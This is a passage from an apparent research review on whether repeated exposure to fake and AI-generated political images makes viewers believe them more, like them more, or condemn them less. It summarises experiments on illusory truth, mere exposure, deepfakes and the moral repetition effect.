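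The people who make the images are in the participants' position, as are supporters who share them knowing they are false. They act repeatedly and knowingly, and their side may gain. A press office that moves from cartoons to a doctored arrest photograph would fit the pattern of small lies growing into larger ones, but a change of staff, better software, or a judgement that nobody would punish the office could explain the move equally well.

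## Whether repetition makes fake images believed or liked

Repetition may weaken voters' reactions to a fake picture, which is habituation. It may also increase their belief that the picture is genuine, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and their liking for it, which they call the mere-exposure effect. A person can show either of these last two effects without the other, since people like some pictures they know are fake and believe some pictures they hate.

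### Repeated claims

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the original experiment in 1977. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of repeated opinions, describes the design. Participants judged the validity of true and false statements, then did so again two and four weeks later, when some statements were repeated and others were new. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, including the false ones. The statements included a true one, that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too, and a false one, that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Hardly anyone could have known which were true. Researchers have mostly used obscure statements since then, so that people can't rely on what they already know.

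*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repeated statements got higher truth ratings than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations (g = 0.37). If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen repeated statement would outscore a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. For news headlines, the material closest to political posts, the gap was only 0.17 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34), which means a repeated headline would outscore a new one about 55% of the time.

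An earlier review, cited by Ye and colleagues, found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a significant result, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished. Ye's group also had concerns about possible bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but those studies did not report reliably larger effects than the others. The effect is almost certainly real, but its size varies widely between studies.

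Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand tested the effect of repetition on belief in fake news in 2018. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) describes the procedure. Participants said how willing they would be to share 12 headlines, half of them false, did some unrelated tasks, and then rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, including the original 12. They rated the headlines they had already seen as more accurate, by a similar amount for true and false ones. Repetition accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. In a later experiment by Smelter and Calvillo, participants first rated how funny the headlines were, and the figure was 20%. Calvillo and Smelter suspect that the effect was smaller in the 2018 study because people deciding whether to share a headline already think a little about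 whether it is true.

According to the review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, Pennycook's group found the effect even for headlines flagged by debunking services. The wording of a label seems to matter, because in experiments labelling a claim "disputed" has had little impact, while labelling it "false" has removed the effect. Ye and colleagues found that when researchers told participants after a statement that it was untrue, participants even trusted repeated statements less than new ones (g = −0.91 for immediate feedback and −1.12 for delayed feedback). These estimates come from two and seven results respectively, so the exact figures deserve little weight. An "AI-generated" label on a campaign ad is more like "disputed" than "false", because viewers learn how the picture was made but not whether the event happened.

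Researchers disagree about whether repetition increases belief in claims that hardly anyone would accept. Ye and colleagues report that it did not reliably do so for extremely implausible statements, but Lisa Fazio, Rand and Pennycook concluded in 2019 that it increases belief in plausible and implausible statements equally. Both could be right. Suppose that repetition raises belief in every claim by 0.37 standard deviations on an underlying scale. A claim that 50% of people accept would then rise to 64%, which is easy to detect, while one that 1% accept would rise to 2.5%, which most experiments would miss. Among a million people who saw the fighter-jet video again, the smaller rise would still mean 15,000 extra believers. That is an upper guess, because the video is obviously a cartoon.

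Believing a claim more does not always change what people do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who saw them once (2.56 versus 2.18), but were no less willing to be vaccinated. Sharing is easier to influence. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, participants were more likely to share statements they had encountered before because they thought the statements were more accurate.

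### Why ease can feel like truth

The usual explanation for the effect is that repetition increases processing fluency. Suppose a voter reads on Monday that the governor has closed forty rural clinics. Picturing the clinics and connecting them with the governor takes a little effort. When she reads the claim again on Thursday, she takes it in faster, so it feels easy. People notice such feelings more readily than their causes, so she does not realize that the claim feels easy because she read it on Monday. In her experience, true and coherent claims tend to be easy to follow, so she concludes that this one is probably true.

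*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* lays out this reasoning and notes that more readable colours can also make a claim seem truer. Ease of processing is a reasonable guide to truth when it comes from a claim's coherence, but it misleads when it comes from the typeface or from a campaign repeating an ad.

People also appear to learn the connection between ease and truth. In one experiment that Ye and colleagues describe, participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, and the effect reversed. Neither intelligence, payment for accurate answers, nor even knowledge of the facts seems to offer much protection against the effect.

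A newer explanation, the referential theory, places less weight on the feeling. Each repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a claim, and a claim whose parts are well connected seems truer. Two posts that mention the governor and the clinics but contradict each other would therefore not make each other more believable. A paraphrase should work as well as an exact repeat. The pooled results are consistent with this, with an effect of g = 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for identical wording, a difference that could be chance. If pictures work the same way, five different AI images illustrating one false story could each make the story more believable, even to a viewer who sees each image once.

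In the pooled studies, repetition increased belief in true statements (g = 0.46) and false ones (g = 0.33) to a similar degree. In signal detection terms, a viewer whose feed repeats everything equally would become more reluctant to say "fake", so c would rise, but she would tell fake from real as well as before. A feed that repeats fakes more often than genuine pictures does more damage. If repetition makes only the fakes look more genuine, by 0.37 standard deviations, the d' of the balanced viewer described earlier falls from 1.68 to 1.31, even though her eyes are no worse. The 0.37 comes from written statements, so the loss for pictures could be smaller or larger.

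### When familiarity suggests a fake

If people learn what ease means, they could also learn to treat it as a sign that a claim is false, much as experienced readers of murder mysteries distrust the obvious suspect. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, apply this reasoning to social media. On their ecological account, people interpret ease according to the setting. People know that false stories spread widely on social media, so a claim that feels familiar there might seem more likely to be fake news.

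They compared this account with two others. The positivity account holds that ease is pleasant and so pushes people towards favourable judgments such as "true". According to the amplification account, ease strengthens whatever judgment people are making, favourable or not. The three accounts make different predictions when the question changes, so the researchers varied the question but kept the same kind of statement. In three preregistered experiments, with 49, 152 and 200 participants, people read statements for two and a half seconds each, then judged them along with an equal number of new ones.

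| Question | Positivity | Amplification | Ecological | "Yes" to new statements | "Yes" to repeated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | More yes | More yes | More yes | 51% | 69% |
| Is it false? | Same or fewer | More yes | Same or fewer | 48% | 40% |
| Has it been used as fake news on social media? (49 people) | Same or fewer | More yes | More yes | 42% | 52% |
| The same question (152 people) | Same or fewer | More yes | More yes | 41% | 56% |

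Only the ecological account predicts the direction of every result. Participants called true statements fake news about as often as false ones.

The question "Has this been used as fake news on social media?" allows a less interesting explanation because it is partly about circulation. Someone who finds a statement familiar, but has forgotten seeing it on the screen a few minutes earlier, may suppose she saw it online and answer yes without having a view on whether it is false. The experiments did not distinguish yes answers given for this reason from others. The question "Is it false?" is less ambiguous, and repetition made people more trusting when they answered it.

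The finding still matters for AI images, because viewers can ask different questions about the same picture. Someone catching up on the news wonders at most whether the event happened, and familiarity would make the picture more convincing. Someone who has read a lot about deepfakes wonders whether the picture is fake, and familiarity might then count against it, even if it is genuine. Corneille and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to judge fakeness instead of truth could limit the harm from repeated misinformation, but their own results show that true claims would lose credibility too.

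### Judging accuracy at first sight

Repeating a claim increases belief in it much less when people judged whether it was true the first time they saw it. In Ye and colleagues' pooled results, the effect of repetition was 0.47 when people first just read the statements and 0.42 when they first did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were. When they first judged whether the statements were true, the effect was 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero.

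Calvillo and Smelter tested whether repetition makes headlines seem more accurate, using real and fake headlines, each with its picture. Participants first rated 16 headlines for either interest or truthfulness, then rated the accuracy of those 16 and 16 new ones. In the first experiment, with 172 people, repetition raised perceived accuracy by d = 0.33 after interest ratings and d = 0.10 after truthfulness ratings (d, like g, is a difference in standard deviations). The gap between the two groups was not quite statistically significant, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 403 people and only political headlines. This time the effects were 0.38 and 0.13, and the gap was significant. It was clearest for false headlines, where repetition raised the accuracy score from 2.07 to 2.28 on a four-point scale after interest ratings, but only from 2.17 to 2.18 after truthfulness ratings.

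Most people scrolling through a feed are closer to the group that rated interest. A prompt to consider accuracy might therefore help, but only if people can judge accuracy correctly. Calvillo and Smelter cite experiments in which Nadia Brashier and colleagues found that an early truth judgment removed the effect only when participants knew enough to recognise the false statements. People often do not know enough to recognise fake AI videos. Hashmi's participants took about half of the fakes for real on first viewing, and pausing to consider accuracy does not help a viewer who then decides that a deepfake is genuine. Ye and colleagues also report that the protection seems to disappear after about two days.

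Party loyalty mattered more than repetition in the second experiment. Republicans and Democrats gave headlines that suited their side an average score of 2.77 and headlines that suited the other side 2.21, a gap about five times the average gain from repetition (0.11). Repetition worked about equally well on both kinds of headline, so a partisan who sees a fake attacking her own candidate ten times may believe it slightly more, but still much less than one that flatters the candidate.

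### Repeated pictures

All of that evidence concerns words, sometimes with a picture attached. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) tested pictures directly in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected their data. Participants saw a mixture of genuine and AI-generated images, then rated the credibility of those images and new ones. They rated the repeated images as more credible, whether genuine or AI-generated. The increase held across many categories of image and varied little from one image to the next, so a few unusually persuasive pictures cannot explain it.

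The effect was stronger among participants who gave images low credibility ratings in general, according to Tel Aviv University, where the lead researcher works. The university's summary suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. A simpler explanation is that a rating of two out of ten has more room to rise than a rating of eight. Either way, the result does not support the idea that being generally suspicious protects people.

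Hashmi's participants, by contrast, mistook fewer fakes for real the second time. But they had learned the correct answer after every video, and the pooled studies of statements show that such feedback can reverse the effect of repetition. Hashmi and colleagues claim to have shown neither illusory truth nor mere exposure. The two experiments are compatible if seeing a fake again makes people believe it more when it hasn't been corrected and less when it has. Outside the laboratory, corrections usually arrive later than the fakes and reach fewer people.

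Ahmed, Bee and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes*, surveyed 8,070 people in eight countries about deepfakes that had circulated publicly, including fakes of Vladimir Putin, Mark Zuckerberg and Tom Cruise. In every country, people who had already seen a clip were more likely to think its claim accurate than people seeing it for the first time, whether or not the clip was political. The link was stronger among people who relied on social media for news. Respondents in Singapore were the least likely to be taken in, followed by those in Vietnam and the Philippines, according to NTU Singapore (2025), the university that ran the study.

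The university titled its announcement *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims*. A survey that compares different people cannot establish that exposure has this effect. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are heavy social media users and 700 are light users. Among the heavy users, 60% have already seen a clip and 50% would believe it whether or not they had seen it. Among the light users, both figures are 20%. Seeing the clip has no effect on belief, yet 37% of those who have seen it believe it, against 25% of the rest, because heavy users are more likely both to have seen it and to believe it. Ahmed and colleagues measured social media use, so they could adjust for it, but people differ in many other ways that affect both what they see and what they believe.

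Faulty memory can also create the pattern, because a respondent who finds a clip plausible may wrongly feel that she has seen it before. Still, the survey shows that the association found in laboratories also appears with well-known deepfakes in very different media systems. It gives no sign that earlier exposure had made people warier overall, although the other differences could hide a small gain in wariness. Grinfeld's experiment is better evidence that repetition is the cause, because the researchers controlled which images people saw twice.

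### Damage without belief

A repeated fake can harm its target even if nobody comes to believe it more. Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber tested this in the United States and the Netherlands in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (*Communication Research*, 2026). Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

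In 2021, more than 3,000 adults answered questions at the start of a one-week study, two days later, and three days after that. Some watched a genuine political address and others a manipulated one. The American fake showed Representative Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, apparently sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants. Before the video, some participants read advice on spotting false news. Others read a point-by-point fact-check straight after it.

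Participants in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. A second viewing did not make the fakes more believable, but among the American participants it worsened the damage to the politician's reputation. The harm was greatest among people who had supported the politician, partly because opponents' ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale. The videos did not change political opinions. For example, seeing Pelosi appear to approve of the Capitol riot did not make participants view it more favorably. Most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had gone by the end of the week.

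The averages could also mean that only a minority who were fooled thought worse of Pelosi. If a quarter of viewers believed the clip and rated her two points lower, the average would fall by half a point even if everyone else ignored it. The fact-checks are evidence against this explanation, because they made people believe the video even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. If the damage had come entirely from belief, reducing belief should have reduced the damage. The explanation could still be right, but only if the fact-checks mainly persuaded people who already had doubts and did not change the minds of those who firmly believed the video.

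Another experiment reached a different result on fact-checks. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fakes implying that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos substantially harmed attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, whether they were made with AI or conventional editing, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. The subject of the fake may explain the disagreement. A scandal is a specific allegation, and once a fact-check has refuted it, there may be little left to hold against the politician. Pelosi's viewers had watched her appear to say something shocking, and learning that she never said it does not erase having watched it. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the researchers also used different measures and samples, which may contribute to the disagreement.

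The Hameleers videos were extreme and had small visual glitches, and actors imitated the voices. This made them easy to doubt, which probably explains why a second viewing did not increase belief in them. They resemble the crudest campaign deepfakes of 2026 more than the altered arrest photograph, which had no visible flaw and showed something quite plausible. Grinfeld's result is a better guide to pictures like that photograph, so viewers who saw it repeatedly without a correction probably came to trust it slightly more.

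### Liking what is familiar

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people invented foreign words, made-up Chinese-style characters and photographs of men's faces, some once and others up to 25 times. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they rated it. Zajonc called this the mere-exposure effect because the items came with no reward, argument or information. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of the next two decades of research confirmed it. The effect was larger for items shown so briefly that people could not recognise them later, perhaps because people who know they have seen something before can discount the feeling of familiarity. Viewers usually recognise a striking political picture when they see it again, so repetition probably makes them like it only slightly more.

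Experiments on illusory truth often cannot distinguish greater belief from greater liking. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most of them ask only about truth, so a general increase in favourable ratings would look the same as an increase in belief. The experiments by Corneille and colleagues are an exception. They found that repetition made statements seem more like fake news when people judged them in the context of social media, so a general liking for familiar things cannot be the whole explanation.

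Liking does not keep rising. Matthew Montoya and colleagues reanalysed the research in 2017, fitting curves to ratings across many exposures, and found an inverted U. The simplest such curve is

L(n) = L₀ + bn − cn²

where L is liking after n exposures, L₀ is liking at the start, and b and c are positive. The bn term is the gain from familiarity, and the cn² term is a loss, usually put down to boredom, that grows faster than the gain. Liking peaks at n = b/2c and is back where it started at n = b/c. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.01, for example, the peak would come at the tenth exposure and the gain would be gone by the twentieth. Those values only illustrate the shape. A campaign that kept running one AI-made ad would eventually annoy even people who had begun by enjoying it, and might do better to make many versions, which AI makes cheap.

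The theory is less clear about images that people dislike from the start. Repetition might soften the dislike, but Philip Brickman and colleagues reported in 1972 that it could make people dislike things more if they had disliked them to begin with. The Americans who watched the Pelosi fake twice and thought even less of her fit that pattern, though they were rating her, not the video.

Even where dislike does soften, mere exposure may not be the cause. If people rate a cruel AI cartoon at −3 the first time and −1 the tenth, habituation would predict the same change, because a weakening reaction also moves towards zero. But if a picture starts at zero, such as a dull portrait of an invented citizen, mere exposure predicts that its rating will rise, while habituation predicts no change. A researcher who tested only shocking images could not tell from improved ratings whether people had come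 to like the pictures or had stopped reacting to them.

Zajonc's participants came to like faces they had seen more often. If this mere-exposure effect applied to attack ads, Paxton's campaign would have made viewers like Talarico slightly more each time it showed his face. The accusations that came with the face probably outweighed any such effect. The theory describes pictures without a message, but political images nearly always have one.

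### One image or a whole style

Most experiments on repetition show people the same item again. Voters sometimes see one AI picture many times, as the arrest photograph's audience may have done, but more often they see new pictures in a familiar style. Grinfeld's result does not cover that situation, since the gain in credibility was for images participants had already seen. The illusory truth effect does not cover it either, because it applies to a specific claim. Pictures that illustrate the same story can make one another more believable, but a fake about a governor's clinics does not become more believable just because people have seen a fake about a mayor's expenses made with the same software.

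Liking gained through exposure can spread to similar things. Peter Gordon and Keith Holyoak found in 1983 that people who had studied letter strings built on hidden rules preferred new strings that followed the same rules. Leslie Zebrowitz and colleagues found in 2008 that white participants who had seen faces of people of another race then liked new faces of that race better. Similarly, people who see hundreds of glossy AI-made posters may come to enjoy the look and judge the next poster more kindly. The style could plausibly become ordinary this way, though neither experiment used AI images or measured belief.

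Viewers who enjoy a style have usually also learned to recognise it, which might help them identify the next AI-made poster as artificial. Nothing in the research on mere exposure suggests that liking a recognisable style would lead anyone to accept a forgery as a genuine record. The style account also fits soft fakes much better than deepfakes, because the posters and cartoons share a look that people can grow used to, whereas a good deepfake looks like an ordinary photograph. If viewers trust a realistic forgery because its style is familiar, that familiarity comes from genuine photographs and has little to do with how many AI images they have seen.

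## Whether repetition makes deception seem less wrong

A viewer who knows a picture is fake and dislikes it can still mind it less the fifth time she sees it. Psychologists call this the moral repetition effect, in which people judge a wrongdoing as less unethical if they have already come across a description of it. Some experiments on the effect used fake news that participants were told was fake. These experiments come closer than any other research to testing whether repetition weakens people's response to deception.

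### Headlines that readers knew were false

Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, used twelve fake headlines about American politics, each with its photograph, from a fact-checking website. Six appealed to Republicans (one claimed that Hillary Clinton was drunk on election night) and six to Democrats (one claimed that a court had cleared the way to remove Donald Trump from office).

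In their first experiment, 138 Americans saw six of the headlines four times each. Each time, they rated something unrelated to truth or ethics, such as how funny the headline was. After some unrelated questions, the researchers told them that the next headlines were fake news and that non-partisan fact-checkers had confirmed the events did not happen. The participants then rated how unethical and how acceptable it was to publish each of the six familiar headlines and six new ones. The researchers randomly chose which six each person saw beforehand, so the content of the headlines cannot explain a difference between familiar and new ones.

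On a scale from 0 to 100, the participants rated their condemnation of publishing the headlines at 70.4 for new ones and 66.4 for familiar ones. Three more experiments followed.

| Experiment | People | Earlier viewings | Told the headlines were false? | New headlines | Repeated headlines | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 4 | Yes | 70.4 | 66.4 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 796 | 1 | Yes | 77.1 | 75.7 | 0.15 |
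| 3, quick judgments | 761 in both halves | 4 | Yes | 68.2 | 65.4 | 0.21 |
| 3, careful judgments | | 4 | Yes | 71.6 | 70.1 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 296 | 4 | No | 57.4 | 52.8 | 0.28 |

The last column, d_z, is the average difference between a person's ratings of new and repeated headlines, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d_z of 0.26 means about 60% of people were more lenient towards the repeated headlines and the rest were harsher. At 0.15, about 56% were more lenient.

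The second experiment shows that seeing a false headline once before is enough to make people more lenient towards it. Its measure is slightly less clean because it included a question about how much of a lie each headline was, which concerns truth as much as ethics. However, participants mistook a headline for a true one in only 5.7% of cases, and the effect remained when the researchers excluded those cases. The effect did not depend on whether a headline suited the participant's politics in any of the experiments.

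### Belief and liking explain only part of it

Participants in the first experiment did not find the repeated headlines more believable, so belief does not explain why they forgave them. They rated the accuracy of the repeated headlines at 1.45 on a four-point scale and that of the new ones at 1.43, a difference that could easily be chance. The warning just before the ratings is probably the reason. Repetition can make a claim seem truer, but it has little effect when people have just learned that the claim is false.

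Most fakes on social media come without such a warning, so Effron and Raj left it out of their fourth experiment and asked how unethical it would be to share each headline. Participants rated the familiar headlines as more accurate (28.9 against 24.1 out of 100), more likeable (28.5 against 25.2) and more widely seen (36.3 against 33.5). Adjusting for all three ratings shrank the gap in condemnation from 4.6 points to 2.0. More than half of the leniency was therefore associated with greater belief, liking or apparent popularity, and the rest was independent of them. A voter who repeatedly sees an unlabelled deepfake may become more lenient for all these reasons.

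The first experiment is closer to the case of the altered arrest photograph once news of the alteration had spread. Readers who saw the picture again in a story about the forgery knew it was fake, just as the participants knew the headlines were fake. If the result carries over, each new viewing made posting the picture seem slightly less wrong, even to people who had never believed that Nekima Levy Armstrong wept. But the experiment used headlines from obscure publishers, shown with ordinary photographs. A forged picture from the White House may provoke a stronger reaction, and research on habituation suggests that strong reactions fade more slowly.

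### What people did with the headlines

Effron and Raj also asked participants what they would do if an acquaintance posted each headline. In the first experiment, people were more inclined to "like" familiar fakes than new ones (1.73 against 1.55 on a seven-point scale) and to share them (1.62 against 1.49). They were less inclined to block or unfollow the acquaintance (2.29 against 2.47). Familiarity did not reliably change their inclination to post a critical comment. These averages are all near the bottom of the scale, so most people had little intention of doing any of these things. In the third experiment, participants were again more inclined to like familiar fakes and less inclined to block the acquaintance, but they were not significantly more inclined to share.

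The fourth experiment measured actual choices. After rating the headlines, participants had to pick four of the twelve to pass on to people in a later study. They picked an average of 2.25 familiar headlines and 1.75 new ones, where chance would give two of each. Since everyone had to pick four, this shows that repetition influenced which fakes people passed on, but not that it made them pass on more. Nobody had yet told these participants that the headlines were fake, and they believed the familiar ones slightly more, so their choices are weak evidence about people who knowingly share falsehoods.

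Effron and Raj argue that such small effects could matter across billions of social media users. Suppose that people's ratings of how wrong a fake is average 70, with a standard deviation of 30, and that people object publicly only if their rating is above 70. A four-point fall in the average would cut the share who object from 50% to about 45%, or some 50,000 fewer objectors in an audience of a million. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed threshold, which nobody has tested. If people instead object in proportion to how wrong they think something is, objections would fall by about 6% (four points out of 70), so most of the condemnation would remain in either case.

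### Fading emotion

Effron and Raj first suspected that processing fluency explained the effect. Repeated headlines are easier to process, which can make them feel truer, and spreading something that feels true may seem less wrong even to people who would say it is false. If so, repetition should matter less to people who set their feelings aside. In the third experiment, half the participants judged on their first instinct, and the others typed two reasons before rating each headline. Repetition lowered condemnation by 2.8 points in the first group and 1.4 in the second. The difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = .057), and reached it only when the researchers excluded the answers of people who had thought a headline was true. Giving reasons also made people about four points harsher overall, a larger effect than repetition had in either group.

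*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found stronger evidence for a different mechanism, fading emotion. Its seven experiments, six of them preregistered, involved 3,301 online participants and city residents of 55 nationalities. Participants judged the sharing of fake news, real and invented business misconduct, breaches of basic moral principles and everyday wrongs. People who had already read a description of a wrongdoing rated it less unethical and less deserving of punishment. The finding about punishment bears most directly on the norm against deception.

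According to Effron, a wrong produces strong negative feelings at first and weaker ones with each later encounter, and people judge it less harshly because they feel less. Repetition clearly weakened the feelings, since Effron controlled who saw what and negative feelings fell with repetition. The link between feeling and judgment could run the other way if people who come to see an act as less wrong then report less anger. The best evidence against that reading is that the effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion.

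Effron also considered whether repetition makes people think a wrong is common and therefore more acceptable, but found only mixed support. In the fake-news experiments, repetition still had an effect after adjustment for how popular the headlines seemed. This counts against the idea that people were simply learning what others tolerate, at least in the laboratory, where the repetitions came from the researchers and gave no information about other people's behaviour.

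If repetition works through emotion, people who judge by a rule should be less affected than people who judge by how they feel. An election official who checks whether an ad carries the legally required label would reach the same answer on the first complaint and the fiftieth, but a viewer deciding whether to be angry while scrolling has no such rule to apply. It is uncertain how much a rule would protect people, because careful thought removed the effect in Effron's study but at best halved it in the earlier one.

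The fading also partly fits the definition of desensitisation. Participants in the headline experiments saw and judged everything in one sitting. Their response weakened, but the experiments could not show whether it would recover after a break or return after a fresh shock, as a habituated response should.

### Replications by other researchers

Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) tested whether the effect depended on Effron and Raj's small set of headlines. In a registered report for *Nature Communications*, *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, they used a larger and more recent set of false headlines and again found that repetition reduced moral condemnation. This matters because Effron took part in most of the earlier work, and because one or two unusual headlines in a set of twelve could have affected the result.

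Orchinik and colleagues also tested whether asking people to rate a headline's accuracy would keep repetition from weakening their condemnation, since people who ignore whether a headline is true may feel less outrage at it. They found insufficient evidence that the ratings changed the effect of repetition, though they may have missed a small benefit. In research on belief, by contrast, repetition increased belief much less among people who had judged a claim's truth when they first saw it. A platform that asks users to consider accuracy may therefore make them less credulous without preserving their outrage.

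Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) found the same effect for positive stereotypes, which many people hardly recognise as wrong to use. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, they showed Americans stereotypes such as "Italians are family-oriented" for two seconds each. They then explained the moral problems with judging individuals by their group, and 90 participants rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to someone new from that group. Participants rated using familiar stereotypes at 42.1 out of 100 for wrongness and new ones at 44.2 (d_z = 0.27).

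The evidence is thin, since the researchers calculated that the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the effect was real as if it was not. A separate group of 90 people rated the familiar stereotypes as truer, and using a stereotype probably seems less wrong to someone who thinks it accurate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether repetition made people more lenient or more likely to believe the stereotypes. Raunak Pillai and colleagues have also found the effect outside the laboratory, in a two-week experiment with text messages, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less Unethical*.

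### When repetition signals infamy

Outside the laboratory, people usually hear about a scandal again because someone else is talking about it. A reader who sees five newspapers cover one forgery learns that it exists and also infers that many people think it is serious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, call this an infamy inference. They propose that repetition lowers condemnation by dulling emotion, while wide attention raises it by signaling infamy. The net effect depends on which influence is stronger.

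They estimated each process as the product of two numbers:

change in condemnation through emotion = a₁ × b₁

change in condemnation through infamy = a₂ × b₂

Here a₁ is how much repetition changes the emotional reaction, and b₁ is how much condemnation changes with each point of emotion. The other pair works the same way for perceived infamy. Suppose, for illustration, that repetition lowers emotion by 4 points and each point of emotion adds 0.6 points of condemnation, so condemnation loses 2.4 points. Suppose repetition also raises perceived infamy by 3 points and each of those adds 0.2, a gain of 0.6. Condemnation then falls by 1.8. If perceived infamy rose by 12 points instead, the gain would be 2.4 and condemnation would not change, even though the emotional reaction would be just as dulled. The full model also has a third path, because people may take repetition as a sign that such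 conduct is common.

Brady and Effron ran five preregistered experiments with 3,939 participants, using headlines about corporate wrongdoing. Participants had already read about half of the wrongdoings before rating them, and the other half were new. Each repeat came from a different news outlet or person. The measurements supported both the idea that repetition dulls emotion and the idea that it signals infamy. In the second experiment and two supplementary ones, participants condemned the repeated wrongdoings less overall, so the dulling of emotion had the stronger effect.

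In the first of the two supplementary experiments in Brady and Effron's online supplement, different outlets reported the wrongdoings, and 1,003 British participants gave condemnation ratings of 68.7 for familiar ones and 70.5 for new ones. In the second, different social media users shared them, and 807 participants gave ratings of 72.6 and 75.7, a fall of 3.1 points. Repetition had also lowered condemnation by 3.1 points in Effron's 2022 experiments, which used the same wrongdoings but gave no information about sources. The theory predicts a smaller fall when several sources signal infamy. The average fall across the two supplementary experiments was smaller than in the earlier work, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. Since the fall was just as large when different users shared the headlines, a handful of sources may add very little infamy.

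The third main experiment gave a stronger signal of disapproval by showing participants that each wrongdoing they had met repeatedly had drawn over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled their emotions, but they no longer condemned the repeated wrongdoings less than new ones. Brady and Effron take this to mean that the two processes offset each other, though a null result can't establish that they cancelled exactly. The reaction counts also appeared only with the repeated wrongdoings, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged a new wrongdoing with a million negative reactions. They might have judged it far more harshly, which would mean that repetition was still reducing condemnation to some extent.

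Repetition signals that an image is infamous only when people can see that others disapprove of it. Coverage of the altered arrest photograph was largely critical, so a reader who saw it in several outlets had reason to think it infamous. A deepfake that supporters share arrives with likes and approving comments, so its popularity gives viewers no reason to think others condemn it. Most AI-made campaign ads probably draw little public criticism. Infamy might therefore sustain condemnation of a few notorious forgeries, while repetition only dulls the response to routine ones. People could also come to feel less about a notorious forgery and still call it wrong, so a survey that asked only whether it was wrong would miss the change.

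In the experiment with different social media users, repetition reduced condemnation even among the half of participants who imagined that their ratings would appear online, where people they knew might see them. Brady and Effron expected this imagined audience to weaken the effect, but condemnation fell by 3.9 points in this group and by 2.3 points among participants who expected confidentiality. The difference between the groups could be chance (p = .051). An imagined audience puts less pressure on people than a real one, so the result doesn't show how they behave when friends are actually watching.

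### Whether the dulling spreads to new fakes

All of these experiments compare a wrongdoing people have encountered before with one they have not. They do not directly test the third step of the general worry, that people will grow lenient towards forgeries they have never seen. Growing lenient towards one forged photograph would do limited harm if new forgeries still made people just as angry.

At first sight the headline experiments count against such a spread, because people judged the new fakes more harshly than the familiar ones. But every participant had seen some fakes, so the researchers had no group whose reactions were still fresh. Let B be how harshly someone would judge a fake with no earlier exposure in the experiment, g the drop that spreads to all fakes, and s the extra drop for fakes already seen:

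rating of a new fake = B − g

rating of a repeated fake = B − g − s

The difference between the ratings of repeated and new headlines is s, the effect of repeating a particular headline, whatever the value of g, the effect of exposure on judgments of all fakes. In the first experiment, s was about four points. The experiment would have produced the same ratings under different values of B, the rating fakes would get without earlier exposure. If B was 70, the exposure didn't change how people judged new headlines. If B was 80, seeing the six fakes made people judge every fake ten points less harshly. If B was 65, the exposure made people harsher in general. A control group that read only true headlines before judging the fakes would separate these cases.

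There is evidence that the dulling extends a little beyond the exact text people have seen. In Brady and Effron's experiments with news outlets, each wrongdoing had three versions of its headline, and condemnation still fell. It fell by 1.9 points there and by 3.1 points when different people shared an identical headline, so some of the effect may be lost when the description changes. The experiments also used different kinds of sources, so the comparison is only suggestive. Mattavelli's participants carried leniency over from reading a stereotype to applying it to a stranger, but the stereotype stayed the same.

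By analogy, someone who has seen five AI-made pictures illustrating one false story would probably judge the story's makers a little more leniently, even if each picture was new. These results do not apply to a different campaign's fake image of a different person.

A forgery is upsetting partly because of whom it harms. If viewers are angry mainly about the harm done to Levy Armstrong, growing used to her picture would not make them indifferent to a forged picture of someone else. Anger at being tricked is the same whoever the victim is, so it might fade across all forgeries. Emotional dulling can clearly generalise in some settings, since a nurse who has dressed hundreds of wounds stays calm when she sees a new one.

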